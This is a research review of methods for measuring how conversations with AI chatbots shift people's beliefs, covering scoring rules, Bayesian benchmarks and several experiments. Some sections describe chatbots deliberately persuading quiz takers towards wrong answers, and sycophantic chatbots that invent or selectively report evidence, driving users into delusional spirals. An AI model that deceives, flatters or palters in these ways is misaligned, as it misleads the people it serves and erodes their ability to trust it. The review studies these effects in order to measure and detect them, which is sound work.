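The message never mentioned the city's overall good, but it moved the main claim by 5 points through the belief about traffic. A neighbour might also give the main claim 0.5, but already be certain that traffic would fall and worry about the cost to poorer drivers. The same message would not change her view. We can predict this difference from a state that includes the supporting beliefs, but not from the rating of the main claim alone.

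The network does not account for whether a message is true. A language model scores each argument for direction, relevance and rhetorical style, so an invented traffic figure can move the simulated listener as much as an accurate one. An ideal Bayesian listener would consider how likely the message would be if the claim were true. One language model also proposed the beliefs and the arrows connecting them, and another supplied the probabilities by estimating how a randomly selected American adult would answer. A real person may base her opinion on something the network leaves out, and Moore and colleagues accept that people may differ widely in which beliefs matter.

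To test the proposal, they gave the simulation the starting beliefs of each of the 84 participants in turn and ran it through a new conversation. They then compared its final beliefs with those of a human who had started with similar beliefs. The replay error is the average of the errors for the main claim, the related beliefs and the changes in those related beliefs.

| Source of the prediction | Replay error |
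|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.1429 |
| Language model that sees the network's structure in its instructions | 0.1450 |
| Language model without the structure | 0.1454 |
| Held-out human with similar starting beliefs | 0.1507 |

The network's lead over the plain language model is 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues call the result a "pilot signal" because the gaps are small and they had few humans to compare with. Those humans had all discussed the same statement.

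A simulation that always forecasts the group average can predict people better than another person does, without behaving like any particular human. Suppose people who start alike end up spread around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. Two of them chosen at random will differ by about 17 points on average, but a forecast of the group average will miss by only about 12.

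Models with nearly equal replay errors can also work very differently. In another test, the persuader only repeated that the statement was true, or that it was false. This moved the two language models about 8 and 10 points further than GPT-5's real arguments did, but moved the network about 7 points less. Moore and colleagues assume that people would resist repetition, which is plausible, but no human participant faced that persuader.

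### Beliefs that people call central

Experiments on real people also suggest that some supporting beliefs matter more than others. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, describes two online experiments. A language model asked participants about an issue they had strong views on and identified a "focal" belief that they described as central to their attitude. Participants then read a factual argument against the focal belief, an argument against a relevant belief they had not mentioned (a "distal" belief), or an unrelated placebo text.

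Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they targeted, and the beliefs were still weaker a week later. But attitudes changed more, and for longer, when the argument targeted the focal belief.

A common model in psychology, associated with Martin Fishbein, can explain this. It treats an attitude as a weighted sum of beliefs:

attitude = w₁ × belief₁ + w₂ × belief₂ + …

If a woman supports the congestion charge mainly because she believes it would reduce traffic, that belief might have a weight of 0.6, and her belief that it would make streets quieter might have a weight of 0.1. Lowering the first belief by 20 points would lower her support by 12 points, and lowering the second by 20 would lower it by 2. Fact-checks reliably correct people's beliefs but hardly change their attitudes, perhaps because many of the beliefs they correct have little weight.

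People can be wrong about their own reasons, and may name a belief that justifies their attitude but did not cause it. Focal arguments had a larger effect, which suggests that people's answers contain some information about what supports their attitudes. But the interview may have produced part of this effect. Someone who has just told an interviewer that traffic is her main reason may feel obliged to change her mind when an argument undermines it, even if traffic had mattered less to her before.

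A single slider therefore leaves out much of what could determine a person's next answer. Two people who both answer 55 may have been moving in opposite directions, believe different things about traffic, or care about it to different degrees. The slider also doesn't record any false beliefs behind an attitude, such as the belief that a similar charge halved traffic in another city. To detect this kind of manipulation, a researcher would need to ask about that belief, show that the chatbot had planted it, and find out how much the woman's support depended on it.

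Asking about related beliefs after every message soon requires too many questions. Rating five statements at six points in a conversation means giving 30 ratings within the ten minutes that PersuasionTrace allows. Moore and colleagues measured the related beliefs with surveys before and after the conversation.

### When the questions change the answers

Moore and colleagues list reactivity, the effect of measurement on the thing being measured, among their study's limitations. They note that repeated questions can change people's behaviour and may encourage them to keep their answers steady. Someone who has just answered 52 may answer 52 again because she remembers the number. Or the question may make her think harder about the message than she would in an ordinary conversation. The questions could therefore have partly caused the settling that Moore and colleagues saw in the cluster that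 moved a lot.

Other experiments show that a record of an earlier answer can influence later ones. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people for their political opinions and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position. Participants corrected only half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had shifted. A false record is an extreme case, and an accurate one would more likely keep people's attitudes the same.

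*Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs* (Wolfe, Williams and colleagues, 2024) used people's real earlier answers. Participants read a text that contradicted their earlier belief about a contentious topic, such as television violence. Some had to verify that earlier belief before reporting their current one, and this influenced what they reported. Participants in PersuasionTrace do not have to verify their earlier answers, but they can easily remember answers they gave a minute or two before.

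To measure reactivity, researchers would need to randomise how often people give ratings as well as which conversation they have. Half of the persuasion group and half of the control group would give ratings after every message, and everyone else would give them only before and after the conversation. The invented averages below show possible final ratings if all four groups started at 40.

| | Rated only before and after | Also rated after every message |
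|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 54 | 50 |
| Unrelated conversation | 42 | 41 |
| Persuasive effect | 12 | 9 |

Here the repeated questions reduce the persuasive effect by 3 points. Detecting a difference this small takes a large experiment. With a standard deviation of 15 points and n people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is

15 × √(4 / n).

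A study needs a standard error of about 1.07 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the usual significance level. That requires about 780 people per group, or 3,100 in all, 12 times as many as in the PersuasionTrace study.

This design would show whether the questions affected people's final beliefs, but not whether they affected how those beliefs changed during the conversation, because people who answer only before and after give no ratings in between. Researchers could add participants who give one rating during the conversation, after a randomly chosen message. The averages after messages 1, 2, 3 and 4 would then each come from different people. If these averages kept rising while those of the repeatedly questioned group levelled off, the questions would be the likely cause. Like a persuasive effect, this comparison applies only to averages, not to how one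 person's beliefs changed.

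## Asking for probabilities and confidence

Formal models of belief usually represent beliefs as probabilities, called credences, because probabilities obey fixed rules. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.7 must give its denial 0.3. The rules also determine how far a given piece of evidence should move her. Researchers can also compare her probabilities with what happens. If she says "70 per cent" about a hundred forecasts and about 70 of them come true, she is well calibrated.

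Ratings of agreement don't obey the rules of probability. Someone may rate "a congestion charge would cut traffic" at 60 and "a congestion charge would cut traffic and make the streets safer" at 75, because the longer statement makes a better case for the charge. These ratings may describe her attitude accurately, but they would be a mistake as probabilities, since two things can't be more likely together than one of them is alone. Both kinds of answer run from 0 to 100, so they are easy to confuse.

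### Three questions about one claim

Take the claim "A congestion charge would cut car traffic here by a tenth within a year." A researcher could ask the woman how likely it is, how strongly she agrees with it, or how sure she is of her answer. She might think it 70 per cent likely but rate her agreement at 95 out of 100, because she likes the charge and is happy to endorse a claim in its favour.

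"How sure are you?" is ambiguous. If a participant has just chosen "true" over "false", her confidence in that choice should equal the probability she gives the claim, say 70 per cent. If she has just answered "70 per cent", the question is about how firmly she holds that estimate. Suppose she knows of ten cities with a congestion charge, and traffic fell by a tenth in seven of them. A transport planner knows of 100 such cities, and traffic fell by that much in 70. If both use the share of successes as their probability, both say 70 per cent. A chatbot then tells them about five more cities where the charge failed. Her estimate falls to 7/15, or 47 per cent, while the planner's firmer estimate falls only to 70/105, or 67 per cent.

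Participants in some experiments answer two of these questions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of AI assistants with hidden incentives, collected separate ratings of belief and confidence before and after each conversation. The conspiracy experiments used one scale, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". This scale is closer to a probability than a rating of support is, but participants had no particular reason to treat 80 as an 80% chance.

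### Paying people for honest probabilities

Economists give people such a reason by paying them according to a scoring rule, a formula that compares a reported probability with what turns out to be true. The quadratic rule charges a loss of (1 − r)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false, where r is the report. Suppose a person's real credence is p. Her expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

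To find the best report, take the derivative with respect to r:

−2p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r = 2(r − p).

This is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it, so the expected loss is smallest at r = p. She does best by reporting what she believes. If p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 costs

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

while reporting 1 costs 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. A rule with this property is "strictly proper", the term that *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses when it applies the quadratic rule to probabilities reported by language models.

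The squares are essential because without them, a person who believes the probability is 0.7 would do better by claiming to be certain. If the loss were the distance between the report and the truth, reporting 0.7 would give an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 would still give 0.30.

The expected quadratic loss equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p), so reporting r when you believe p adds (r − p)² to it. A small exaggeration therefore adds very little, such as 0.01 for reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7, and someone who finds the question tiring may not bother to be that exact.

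### When the payment stops working

The derivation assumes that people want to maximise their average payment, but many would accept a lower average in exchange for less risk. Suppose the researcher pays £1 minus the loss in pounds. Someone with a credence of 0.7 who reports it honestly earns 91p if the claim is true and 51p if it is false. A cautious person can narrow that gap by reporting a number closer to 0.5. If she values money in proportion to its square root, her best report is about 0.65.

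Researchers can keep people's attitudes to risk from distorting their reports by paying in lottery tickets. Under the binarized scoring rule, a smaller prediction error raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. Cautious people and risk-takers both want the highest chance of winning, because the only possible outcomes are winning the prize or not. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) used this rule with a $6 prize. It did not explain the formula to participants beforehand, because earlier research had found that detailed explanations can make reports less truthful. It told them only that honest answers would give them the best chance of winning the prize.

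People may also misreport their beliefs because of stakes outside the experiment. A man who wants to appear loyal to his party may claim to be certain of something he thinks 70 per cent likely, since this lowers his expected winnings by only 9 per cent of the prize, or 9p if the prize is £1. Someone who would lose money if a claim came true may overstate its probability so that a larger bonus would offset part of her loss.

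*Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) warns that paying people for the probabilities they report can also change what they do elsewhere in the experiment. Suppose a quiz pays a person for a correct answer and then, by the quadratic rule, for how accurately she reports the probability that her answer is correct. She gives two of the four options a 50% chance each and knows that a third is wrong. She can choose the wrong option, report a probability of 0 and collect the full second payment. If that payment is more than twice the payment for a correct answer, she earns more on average this way than by choosing one of the likely options and reporting 50%.

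A scoring rule also needs an outcome. A researcher can wait a year and count the cars, but no count will establish that the charge was "good for this city", and many conspiracy theories concern events that nobody can now investigate. Researchers can instead pay participants for good reasoning. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that tend to agree with their users, included a task that gave participants a starting probability and a signal. They earned $3 if their new probability was within 5 percentage points of the one that Bayes' rule prescribes. This works because the experimenters supplied all the numbers, but it rewards correct calculation more than honest reporting of private beliefs.

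### Equal steps are not equal evidence

Even honest probabilities need care when researchers compare changes. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false).

A rise from 50 to 60 per cent takes the odds from 1 to 1.5, so it needs evidence 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A rise from 90 to 99 per cent takes the odds from 9 to 99, so the evidence must be 11 times as likely if the claim is true. Taking natural logarithms of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. On this log-odds scale, the first rise is ln 1.5 = 0.41 and the second is ln 11 = 2.40. The second is nearly six times as large, although it covers 9 percentage points instead of 10.

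The log-odds formula was only one of several possible scales for attitudes, but Bayes' rule gives a reason to use it for credences, where it measures how much evidence a change requires. Percentage points are still the right unit for measuring how much a change matters for a choice. If a correct decision is worth £100, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent adds £10 to its expected value, and a rise from 90 to 99 adds £9. Log-odds also cannot handle certainty, because an answer of 100 per cent has infinite log-odds. Replacing it with 99 per cent gives 4.6 and replacing it with 99.9 gives 6.9, so the measured change depends on which replacement is used.

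Kovach and colleagues' experiment shows how different a change in belief can look on the two scales. Their 377 American participants saw photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. When participants had answered 10 per cent or less and the assistant disagreed, their average answer rose from 2.5 to 31.8 per cent. When they had started between 40 and 50 per cent, it rose by only about 8 points.

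The assistant recommended "over 21" for about 83 per cent of people who were over 21 and 30 per cent of those who were not, so that recommendation should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.8. If we treat the recommendation as independent of what the participant had seen, Bayes' rule would raise an estimate of 2.5 per cent to about 7, and one of 45 per cent to about 69. By this standard, participants moved much too far from extreme answers and too little from moderate ones.

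That standard is open to challenge. Participants and the assistant judged the same photograph, so their opinions were not independent. People who answered "2.5 per cent" may often have been wrong, in which case a large correction was sensible. Only half the participants knew how accurate the assistant was, although both halves responded in much the same way. Kovach and colleagues point out that when someone does not know how a source produces its messages, there is no unique Bayesian answer without further assumptions. A person talking to a chatbot usually has to guess how reliable it is, and whether it is trying to lead her to a particular conclusion, before she can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change her belief.

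### Changing sides and changing strength

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) separated the side a person takes from how strongly they take it. Each of its 304 American participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not be set to 50. The slider showed the probability that a factual claim was true or, for opinions, how much the participant agreed. For each one, participants set the slider, read an answer that a language model had written in advance, and set the slider again with their first position still marked on it.

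The researchers varied the detail and tone of the AI's answers. Brief answers had one fact and one citation, while detailed ones had at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or definite ("Undoubtedly"). The AI was always right about the facts, though participants did not know this. It supported their opinion half the time.

Wu and colleagues subtract 50 from each rating. The sign of the result gives the person's stance, and its size gives the strength of their belief. They record a belief switch when the sign changes. They calculate belief shift the same way Moore and colleagues calculate persuader-relative change, so movement towards the AI's position always counts as positive.

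Suppose the AI supports a statement. Someone whose confidence in it rises from 5 to 45 has not switched sides, but she has moved four times as far as someone who switches by going from 45 to 55. In 38 per cent of trials, people moved towards the AI's position without changing sides, and a count of switches would miss all of these. People switched to the AI's side in 21 per cent of trials and did not move in 22 per cent.

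More detail increased both the average shift and the likelihood of switching sides. The average shift was 10.6 points after hedged answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after definite ones. Both increases over hedged answers were statistically significant, but only neutral answers significantly increased switching. Researchers would therefore need both measures to see that a definite tone increased shifts without clearly making people more likely to change sides. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence discourages people from changing sides. However, their model compares each tone only with hedging, so it does not establish that definite and neutral answers differed in their effect on switching.

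People moved away from the AI's position in 19 per cent of trials, but some of this apparent defiance came from misreading the AI. When the researchers measured movement against the position participants thought the AI had taken, the figure fell to 12 per cent.

Belief shifted by 15.4 points on facts and 10.9 on opinions, but the first figure is a change in probability and the second a change in agreement, so they are in different units. The AI's record also differed between the tasks. Counting switches from one side to the other makes the comparison a little easier, because people take sides in both tasks. However, someone with no view had to choose 49 or 51 and could then "switch" by moving 2 points.

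The slider also does not measure how firmly people held their answers. Wu and colleagues treat distance from 50 as conviction, so a meteorologist with excellent evidence that the chance of rain is 51 per cent would count as having almost no conviction.

### Quiz questions with known answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with 1,242 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite. The 888 quiz takers each answered ten questions with two possible answers and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Some worked alone. The others first chatted about each question with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

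The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10 bonuses. This gave quiz takers a reason to choose the answer they thought more likely, but not to report their confidence honestly. Someone who was 51 per cent sure of an answer and someone who was 99 per cent sure of it would both choose it and earn the same credit.

The average in the fourth column below gives equal weight to the two directions of persuasion.

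| Quiz takers | Correct when persuaded towards the truth | Correct when persuaded away from it | Average correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | – | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% | 75.3% |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 78.9% |

People working alone were right 70.2 per cent of the time, so accuracy had less room to rise than to fall. Claude's truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, which cut errors by about 41 per cent. Its deceptive persuasion lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, which cut correct answers by about 22 per cent. The larger drop therefore doesn't establish that Claude is better at deceiving than at informing. When Liu and colleagues left out the 12 easiest questions, the gain grew to 15.3 points and the loss shrank to 10.9. In a second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3, accuracy was 75.3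 per cent for people working alone, 83.6 after truthful persuasion and 57.8 after deceptive persuasion.

Because the questions had known answers, the researchers could tell which conversations had left people better informed. If the questions had been about congestion charges and carbon targets, Claude would have appeared persuasive in both directions, and the control group could not have shown which answers were wrong.

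Questions with known answers also help quiz takers judge the advice they get. When people stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5 per cent of the time instead of 72.6), apparently because they had noticed that it was unreliable. People who hear a one-sided case for a policy seldom get such a clear warning.

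About a third of the questions were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. The researchers scored these once the outcomes were known. Persuaders could not know the outcome, so they received the recent trend, which was right for 14 of the 18 forecasts. A persuader told to be truthful could therefore have argued in good faith for an answer that proved wrong. One outcome is also weak evidence of whether a forecast was reasonable, because things with a 30 per cent chance happen quite often.

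The confidence ratings are harder to interpret. Conversations with human persuaders raised confidence by about 9 points but did not change average accuracy. With Claude, confidence rose by 12 points while accuracy fell slightly. Part of the rise in confidence may come from having longer to think, since people with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on each question, while people working alone could move on after 20 seconds. It is also unclear whether the ratings are probabilities. With two options, a pure guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right, but a person who is guessing may well rate her confidence at 0. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered quiz questions for a payment that depended on their stated confidence. Their average confidence was 70 per cent and their accuracy was 66 per cent.

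People can also become more confident in a wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either one AI adviser or two AIs arguing opposite sides. Among those with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer, confidence rose by 20.0 per cent with the single adviser and 9.9 per cent with the debate.

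Honest probabilities would show changes that marking answers right or wrong would miss. Suppose a quiz taker gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and a deceptive chatbot talks her down to 0.55. She still chooses the right answer, so her accuracy is unchanged, but her quadratic loss rises from 0.1² = 0.01 to 0.45² = 0.20. *Confirmation bias* (2025) collected probabilities before and after people talked with a language model about questions with known answers. The estimated probability of the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.75, while that of the model's guess rose from 0.53 to 0.81. People became better informed on average, but their probabilities rose more for the model's guess than for the correct answer.

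### Few chatbot experiments pay for probabilities

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that combine a persuasive conversation with payment for honest probabilities are scarce. Most have only some of the parts.

| Experiment | Contact with AI | What people reported | What the payment rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovach and colleagues | One-line recommendation | Probability before and after | Honest probabilities |
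| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Chatbot on some tasks | Probability after a signal | Closeness to the Bayesian answer |
| Wu and colleagues | Answer written in advance | Probability or agreement, before and after | Accuracy on factual claims |
| Liu and colleagues | Live conversation | Choice of answer, then confidence | Correct answers |

Moore and colleagues instead paid human persuaders $1 for every 20 points the other person's slider rating moved in the assigned direction. The payment motivates the persuader but gives the other person no reason to rate their belief honestly.

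Combining the parts would not be difficult for claims that someone can check. Kovach and colleagues paid participants for one report drawn at random, with earlier and later answers equally likely to count. This gave participants a reason to be honest both times and kept them from hedging one answer against the other. Researchers could use the same method before and after a conversation about whether a congestion charge will cut traffic by a tenth, if participants could wait a year for their money. This would measure the woman's forecast of the traffic, but researchers could not use any scoring rule to reward her for saying honestly whether quieter roads are worth the charge, because no one can check her answer.

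## Models of a rational listener who is misled

A scoring rule can reward people for reporting their credences honestly, but deception may have produced those credences. To find out, a researcher needs to know what the listener should have concluded from what she heard. Bayes' rule gives an answer. Two formal models use it to show how someone can draw the right conclusion from each message, given what she assumes about its source, and still become confident of something false.

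### A credence of 0.7 that should be 0.5

Suppose a woman gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that a congestion charge would cut traffic by a tenth. A chatbot tells her that it would. She assumes that the chatbot has checked the evidence, and would say this with probability 0.7 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. Written with probabilities instead of odds, Bayes' rule is

new credence = (old credence × chance of the report if true) / (old credence × chance of the report if true + (1 − old credence) × chance of the report if false),

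which gives

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

But suppose the chatbot had guessed that she liked the charge and would have told her this whether or not it was true. Both chances are then 1, and the rule gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the report should not have changed her belief.

Her credence is 0.2 too high because her model of the speaker is wrong, not because she miscalculated. We cannot tell this from her ratings, because another woman who hears the same sentence from a chatbot that does check the evidence also goes from 0.5 to 0.7, and is right to do so.

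The Bayesian benchmark is the credence a listener would reach by Bayes' rule if she knew how the speaker chose its words. Matching this benchmark is not the same as being accurate. Unlike the safe shifts for recommender systems, the benchmark doesn't require anyone to decide which changes are harmless.

### Chatbots that agree with the listener

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and validate what they say. Some people have become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with sycophantic chatbots. One accountant came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ask whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

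Their model has a single fact, H, which is either 1 or 0. In their example, 1 means that vaccines are safe and 0 that they are dangerous. The truth is 1, and the listener starts with a credence of 0.5. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The listener voices an opinion, which she picks at random according to her credence. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
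2. The chatbot privately looks up two pieces of evidence, such as news stories. In the simulations, each favours the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4.
3. The chatbot makes a report about one of them. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, which means that it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π it is sycophantic, and makes whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, true or not.
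4. The listener updates her credence by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy parameter π runs from 0 for a chatbot that never flatters to 1 for one that always does. Chandra and colleagues take 0.5 to 0.7 as a rough estimate for leading models, based on tests from 2025.

The basic listener is naive. She assumes that π is 0, so she treats every report as a true piece of evidence picked at random, and multiplies the odds of whichever side it favours by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A catastrophic delusional spiral occurs if she reaches a set confidence in the falsehood within a set number of rounds, which were 99 per cent and 100 rounds in the simulations. She reaches 99 per cent once reports for the falsehood outnumber reports for the truth by 12, because the odds need to reach 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

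If c is her present credence in the truth, the chance that the next report favours the truth is

π × c + (1 − π) × 0.6.

With π = 0.5 this chance starts at 0.55, so the conversation tends to inform her. But if the first two reports favour the falsehood, c drops to 0.31 and the chance drops to 0.45. From then on she is more likely to move further from the truth than back towards it. The chatbot only agrees with what she says and does not aim to convince her that vaccines are dangerous, but as she comes to believe they are, she says so more often.

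Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and happened in half of all conversations at π = 1. The table shows the chances of a spiral that follow from the model's rules if the conversation can go on indefinitely. Most of these chances are somewhat lower if the conversation stops after 100 rounds.

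| π | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot may report only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

False reports alone do not explain these numbers. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of pleasing ones, and it caused fewer spirals at every level of π above 0. At π = 0.5, the same calculation gives 9 per cent for random claims and 31 per cent for flattery.

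A flattering chatbot can still mislead the listener when it reports only true facts, because it can choose which of its two pieces of evidence to report. This is a form of paltering. When the listener says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support her unless both pieces favour safety, which happens 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). She therefore hears support for her false opinion 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent from an impartial chatbot.

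### Listeners who know about flattery

In another version, the listener knows everything about how the chatbot works except the value of π. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and uses the conversation to estimate π and H together. This made spirals much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values, the flattery was so obvious that she soon stopped trusting the chatbot. A truthful flatterer was harder to detect because it sometimes has to disagree with her, and it misled informed listeners more often than one that could make things up.

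An informed listener who starts at even odds has at most about a 1 per cent chance of reaching 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood. To move her that far, a conversation must be at least 99 times as likely to occur if the falsehood is true as if it is not. If the falsehood were true, the probabilities of all such conversations would add up to at most 1, so in reality they add up to at most 1/99. This limit is an average over the values of π that she thinks possible, so her risk may be higher at some of them. The limit does not apply to the naive listener, because she is certain of something untrue about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a tiny increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

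The model also omits some effects of flattery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages. A user who is told that her idea could be worth billions may mistake this for evidence in its favour, or become less willing to look for faults in it.

### Confidence without an average shift

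Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study a chatbot that picks its examples as if the listener's latest proposal were true. They prove that this chatbot does not change the average credence of a group of naive listeners, even though individuals grow more confident.

Suppose 100 listeners each have a credence of 0.5 in a claim, but 50 say that it is true and 50 say that it is false. Each then has a 0.6 probability of hearing a report that supports the opinion she gave. Of those who said "true", 30 hear a report for the claim, and of those who said "false", 20 do. So 50 listeners rise to 0.6 and the other 50 fall to 0.4. The average is still 0.5, but everyone has become more confident without learning anything, and further rounds spread their credences further apart. An experiment that compared their average rating with a control group's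 would find no persuasive effect.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people, who had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone began with 2-4-6. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. After the first round, the sequences came from GPT-5.1, whose instructions varied by group.

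| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's proposed rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the participant's proposed rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Suppose a person is trying to work out whether a rule allows any even numbers or only even numbers that go up by two, and one in twenty sequences of even numbers goes up by two. If she thinks the AI draws at random from the sequences the rule allows, seeing 8-10-12 should lead her to multiply the odds of the narrower rule by 20. But if the AI chose 8-10-12 because she had proposed the narrower rule, the sequence is no evidence about which rule is correct. The uninstructed AI produced results much like those of the AI told to confirm people's guesses.

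The changes in confidence do not strictly measure belief shifts, because participants could propose a new rule in each round, so their last rating may concern a different claim from their first. In addition, about 16 per cent of the people who saw random sequences gave no final rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. Discovery rates are easier to interpret, though the difference between the groups that saw confirming and disconfirming sequences was too small to rule out chance.

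### A platform that knows which products are glossy

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to online shopping. A platform offers a customer one product at a time, either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and she learns about it by using it. Only bad products produce bad news, which arrives at rate γ unless the product is "glossy". A glossy product has some attraction that hides its faults for a while, like a mobile game with beautiful graphics that lets beginners win. The gloss wears off at rate ρ.

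The customer knows that some bad products are glossy. As long as she has had no bad news, her credence μ that the product is good keeps rising. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023), in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, an earlier version of the paper, derive a formula for it. In the simplest case, where gloss never wears off, it becomes

μ after time t = μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀) × (λ + (1 − λ) × e^(−γt))),

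where μ₀ is her initial credence and λ is the share of bad products that start out glossy. If both are 0.5 and γ is 1 per month, her credence rises to 0.59 after one month without bad news and 0.66 after three. As long as the platform knows no more than she does, she is right to become more confident.

The platform then learns from data on similar customers which products start out glossy for her. In the model, only bad products are glossy, so the platform knows that these are worth 0. She does not realise that it knows this, so she infers nothing from its choice of which product to offer her. If the product is glossy, her credence that it is good still rises from 0.50 to 0.66. The platform sets the price equal to her credence, so the price she pays for a worthless product rises too.

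Her credence is a state variable in this model because it determines the price and helps determine what the platform offers next. The state also includes how likely she thinks it is that a bad product would still be glossy, because this affects her next credence. Suppose her credence in each of two products is 0.6, but she puts this second probability at 0.5 for one and 0.9 for the other. On a day without bad news, her credence in the first product rises five times as fast as her credence in the second.

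More data can help or harm her, depending on how long gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, bad news would soon end sales of a glossy product, so the platform steers her towards better ones. If it lasts, the platform does better by selling her glossy products. In that case, Acemoglu and colleagues show that a wider choice of products can leave her worse off, because the platform is more likely to have something glossy to offer.

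Suppose, for example, that she has a credence of 0.5 that each product is good, and that half of the bad products and none of the good ones are glossy. A quarter of all products are then glossy, and a non-glossy product has a 2/3 chance of being good. With two products and lasting gloss, the platform offers a non-glossy product only if neither is glossy, which has probability 0.75² = 0.56. The first product she sees is therefore good with probability 0.56 × 2/3 = 0.38.

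| Situation | Her credence in the first offer | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Platform cannot identify glossy products | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lasting gloss, 2 products | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Lasting gloss, 10 products | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Gloss that fades quickly, 2 products | 0.50 | 0.63 |

She misunderstands the platform in the same way in the last three rows, but in the last row she benefits from the mistake, because she pays 0.50 for something worth 0.63 on average. So a listener can be mistaken about a source without the source harming her.

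### Is the listener's mistake bounded rationality?

In both models the state is mainly a credence, and the listener is mistaken about the source. The naive chatbot user thinks that reports are picked at random, and the customer thinks that the choice of offer carries no information. Whether a definition of manipulation based on exploiting bounded rationality would cover either case depends on whether these errors count as bounded rationality.

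Chandra and colleagues argue that we should not blame spirals on lazy or fallacious thinking, because even an ideal reasoner is at risk. Acemoglu and colleagues allow that their customer's mistake could be a behavioural bias, but prefer to explain it by most people's poor understanding of what platforms can do. On this view, she can reason perfectly and still be misled, because her beliefs about the platform are wrong.

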